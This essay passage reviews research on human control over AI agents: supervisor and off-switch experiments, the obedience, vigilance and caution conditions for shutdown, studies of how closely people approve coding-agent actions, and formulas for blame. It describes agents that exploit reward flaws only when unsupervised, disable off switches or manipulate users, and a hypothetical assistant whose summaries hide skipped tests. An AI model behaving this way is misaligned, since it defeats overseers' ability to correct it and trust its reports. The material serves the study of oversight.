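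The AI is the only agent in this graph. The human who overrides it is part of a chance variable, but still makes the final decision on every action. Langlois and Everitt compared four learning algorithms and found that whether this gives the human control over the results depends on how the AI learns.

In their main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor program runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the real action with an abort, which costs 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the version it didn't choose. These rules give the following average rewards for the policies the algorithms learned:

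| Algorithm | Version it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always completed it properly would average 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

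Q-learning credits each reward to the action that was executed. When the supervisor turns an exploit into an abort, the loss counts against aborting, so the estimated value of exploiting stays at 3. Virtual Sarsa makes the same error because it values a situation by what its own policy would do there. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that is executed, so it learns that the real task ends badly and moves to where nobody supervises it. Evolution strategies select whole policies by the reward they earn, which leads them to behave well only in the simulation.

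The supervisor follows the same rule every time, but it stops every real exploit by the Q-learner and none by the agent trained with evolution strategies. If the supervisor were replaced by a person who would relax the rule if exploits became harmless, that person would pass the causal test, but the second agent would still get past them.

Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learner even though it earns the least, because its failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious. The Q-learner also has no incentive to avoid or disable its supervision. In another environment, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it.

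But ignoring interference has a drawback. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the ones that disabled the switch avoided it. A designer can get good behaviour in both cases by recording the drunk agent's intended actions, so that Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment.

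Kenton and colleagues draw a link from the override mechanism to the AI's rule because they assume that agents choose best responses. The Q-learner also lacks this link, but it still counts as an agent, since different rewards would teach it a different policy. The environments were tiny, so the results don't predict how a modern coding agent will react to refusals, but they do show that the power to override an AI can have very different effects under different training methods.

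### Three conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what has to be true for a person's instructions to keep outcomes acceptable. They study the simplest instruction, a request to shut down:

```
AI's first decision → Human's request → AI's second decision → Shutdown → Human's utility
```

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could shape the conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave, or open a new chat window after the user asks it to stop. The definition has three conditions, where U is the human's utility and 0 is a neutral outcome:

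```
obedience:  P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1
vigilance:  the human requests shutdown whenever
            E[U | observations] < E[U if shut down | observations]
caution:    E[U if shut down] ≥ 0
```

Obedience includes shutting down any other programs the AI has started. Vigilance means the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing is worse on average, given what they can see. Caution stops the AI from making itself indispensable.

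If all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least 0. When continuing is worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and an obedient AI complies. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

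Suppose an assistant moves a company's data to a new system overnight. Half of these jobs go well and are worth 4. The other half corrupt the data and are worth −6. Stopping a job is normally worth 0, and the programmer can tell from the log which kind of job is running. With these invented numbers, breaking any one condition has the same cost:

| Condition that fails | What happens to a harmful job | Average value |
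|---|---|---|
| None | The programmer stops it | 2 |
| Obedience | The programmer asks, but it continues | −1 |
| Vigilance | The programmer isn't watching, so it continues | −1 |
| Caution: stopping now costs 8 because the assistant has deleted the old system | The programmer lets it continue, since −6 is better than −8 | −1 |

A misled approver also fails the vigilance condition. Suppose the log looks normal whether or not the data is being corrupted. Judging by the log, a job is then worth −1 on average, so a vigilant programmer would stop every job and get 0, but a programmer who trusts the log lets them all run. Carey and Everitt calculate expected utility from what the AI really does, so a human who is honestly mistaken about the AI's behaviour still isn't vigilant. They require the AI to ensure that the human is vigilant, so control is a property of the AI and the human together.

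The programmer who trusts a false log can still be an agent, because they would stop the jobs if they learned that most of them did damage. Someone who stops every job out of habit is vigilant by definition, but fails the causal test because they would stop the jobs whatever the jobs did. Carey and Everitt don't need the human to be an agent, and model the request as a chance variable.

Good outcomes don't prove that the human is in control either. A chatbot could manipulate its user, work out what the user really wants, and then do the opposite of what they ask. If it reads the user correctly, it shuts down whenever it should, which Carey and Everitt call *shutdown alignment*. They then change the user's values, change the requests to match, and check whether the user is still at least as well off as under a shutdown. The manipulative chatbot fails this test if the user now simply wants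 it to obey, because the user gets −1 from it and would get 0 from a shutdown.

An AI that passes this check is *non-obstructive*. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is non-obstructive under every change that preserves the human's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Like the causal test for agency, this check involves changing what a person wants, but it measures how things turn out for the person rather than whether their rule changes.

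The definition is hard to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility. A designer who knew that utility could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training the AI to explain its consequences. Removing the AI's incentive to influence the request also helps, but gives it no reason to keep the human informed. Even an AI that meets all three conditions may manipulate people in other ways. In Carey and Everitt's example, such an AI cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human wouldn't shut it down, because the cure outweighs the harm.

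### How vigilant are real approvers?

An approval rate depends on how many bad requests people see as well as on how carefully they check. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of single commands, up from 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but this doesn't show that they have stopped deciding anything.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides numbers that show this. In one condition, 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, or 73% overall. If only one action in a hundred had gone too far, the same habits would have produced this rate:

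```
0.99 × 94.1% + 0.01 × 40.3% = 93.6%
```

The first group blocks most of the overreach. Someone who approved 94.1% of all requests at random would have almost the same approval rate but block almost none of it. The calculation assumes that people stay just as alert when bad requests are rare, and they probably don't.

Some of those approvals may also have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

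Another 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When they were then asked to approve actions that went beyond the task, they approved 67% of them. Participants in both groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of vigilance.

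Programmers can be overconfident too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". These approvers do respond to consequences, but mainly to those they can easily see.

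Approvers' attention also varies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or rushed they are. The same person may therefore review an agent's actions less carefully in the evening than in the morning.

An approval rate also leaves out requests that never reach a person. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant more autonomy. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude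 Code*, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Someone who approves no individual actions may still be watching and ready to intervene.

Even a refusal may matter little if something else would have stopped the action. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check missed only six of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers refused, so adding the testers to the check would have changed the outcome for only those six. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence because the sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes.

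### An experiment on the approver

To find out whether an approver has dropped out, an experimenter has to change something and watch the response. Three different changes answer three different questions:

| What the experimenter changes | What a response shows |
|---|---|
| Replaces a routine request with a dangerous one | The approver notices what they are approving |
| Changes what a familiar request leads to, and tells the approver | The approver's rule responds to consequences |
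| Replaces some of the approver's answers at random | The outcome depends on the answer |

Anthropic's study made the first kind of change, which is a good test of attention, but a person could pass it by refusing anything that contains the word "delete", whatever the deletion would do. The second change is the causal test for agency. Suppose two programmers each approve 98% of requests to delete a temporary folder. The experimenter then tells them the folder now holds the only copy of some customer records. If one programmer's approval rate falls to 10% and the other's only to 95%, the first programmer was already making a decision when approving the earlier requests.

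A programmer whose rate doesn't fall may have missed the notice, and may still be an agent. But the reason doesn't affect whether the programmer is in control, because the records are gone either way.

The third change measures control directly. In a test environment, the experimenter turns some approvals into refusals and compares the results. If the assistant finds another way to delete the folder, the refusals had no effect, however carefully the programmer decided.

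### Who is answerable?

When an approved action causes harm, people also want to know who is to blame. The causal test doesn't tell them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame by comparing what someone did with what they could have done:

```
difference = P(harm | do(action)) − P(harm | do(alternative)), or 0 if this is negative
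blame      = difference × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N
```

If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest blame. N is larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. Cost is included because we don't usually blame people for failing to make enormous sacrifices, such as giving up their own life to save someone else's.

The probabilities need not be the ones the person had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, honestly believing it is safe. We should judge this doctor by the beliefs they would have had if they had read the warnings.

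Their definition of intention is close to the test in Carey's thesis, which is whether a rejected option would have done just as well if the variable had been guaranteed to come out the same way.

Suppose an assistant earns its score from releasing software quickly, and it proposes to skip the safety tests. This raises the chance of an outage from 5% to 30%. The programmer approves every plan without reading it, so the assistant is the only agent in the loop. But the programmer could have read the plan and rejected it. If reading it costs 1 and N is 10, their blame for an outage is:

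```
(0.30 − 0.05) × (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.225
```

The programmer's blame would be 0 if judged by their own belief that the assistant's plans are always safe, but they are in the same position as the doctor. Nobody intended the outage. The assistant intended a fast release, since it would have had no reason to skip the tests if the release were certain to be fast anyway. The programmer is answerable because of what they could have done, even though their actual decision didn't depend on anything.

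Now suppose the roles are reversed. The programmer reads every plan and adapts to the consequences. The assistant is a frozen model whose summaries don't mention that it skipped the tests, and it would write the same summaries whatever they led to. The programmer is now the only agent. If they had good reason to trust the summary, they reasonably put the risk at 5% whether they approved or not, so their blame is 0. But if the company that supplied the assistant knew about the omissions and could have fixed them at a cost of 2, its blame is 0.25 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.2, although it took no part in the decision. The formula may not apply to the assistant itself, because the definition of blame assumes someone with beliefs and preferences, which a frozen model may not have.

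Lack of control reduces blame. If the inattentive programmer's assistant ignores 80% of refusals, rejecting the plan lowers the chance of an outage by only 5 percentage points, and the programmer's blame falls from 0.225 to 0.045. If the assistant ignores every refusal, the programmer's blame is 0, even if they wanted the outage.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the same conclusion for a poisoner whose victim was certain to be killed anyway, but point out that such certainty is rarely justified. The conclusion is easier to accept because blame in this sense is only one part of moral responsibility, and the poisoner still caused the death and intended it.

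When a panel reviews a plan, the formula can assign each reviewer very little blame, because each may reasonably expect the others to approve it and think that their own vote makes no difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest assessing the group as if it were a single agent, which could have rejected the plan, and then dividing the blame among its members.

To divide responsibility, they cite earlier work by Chockler and Halpern, who set a voter's responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change for that voter's vote to be decisive. Suppose a plan needs approval from two of three reviewers. If all three approve it, k is 1 and each reviewer's responsibility is 1/2. If only two approve it, k is 0 and each of those two has a responsibility of 1, because either could have stopped the plan alone.
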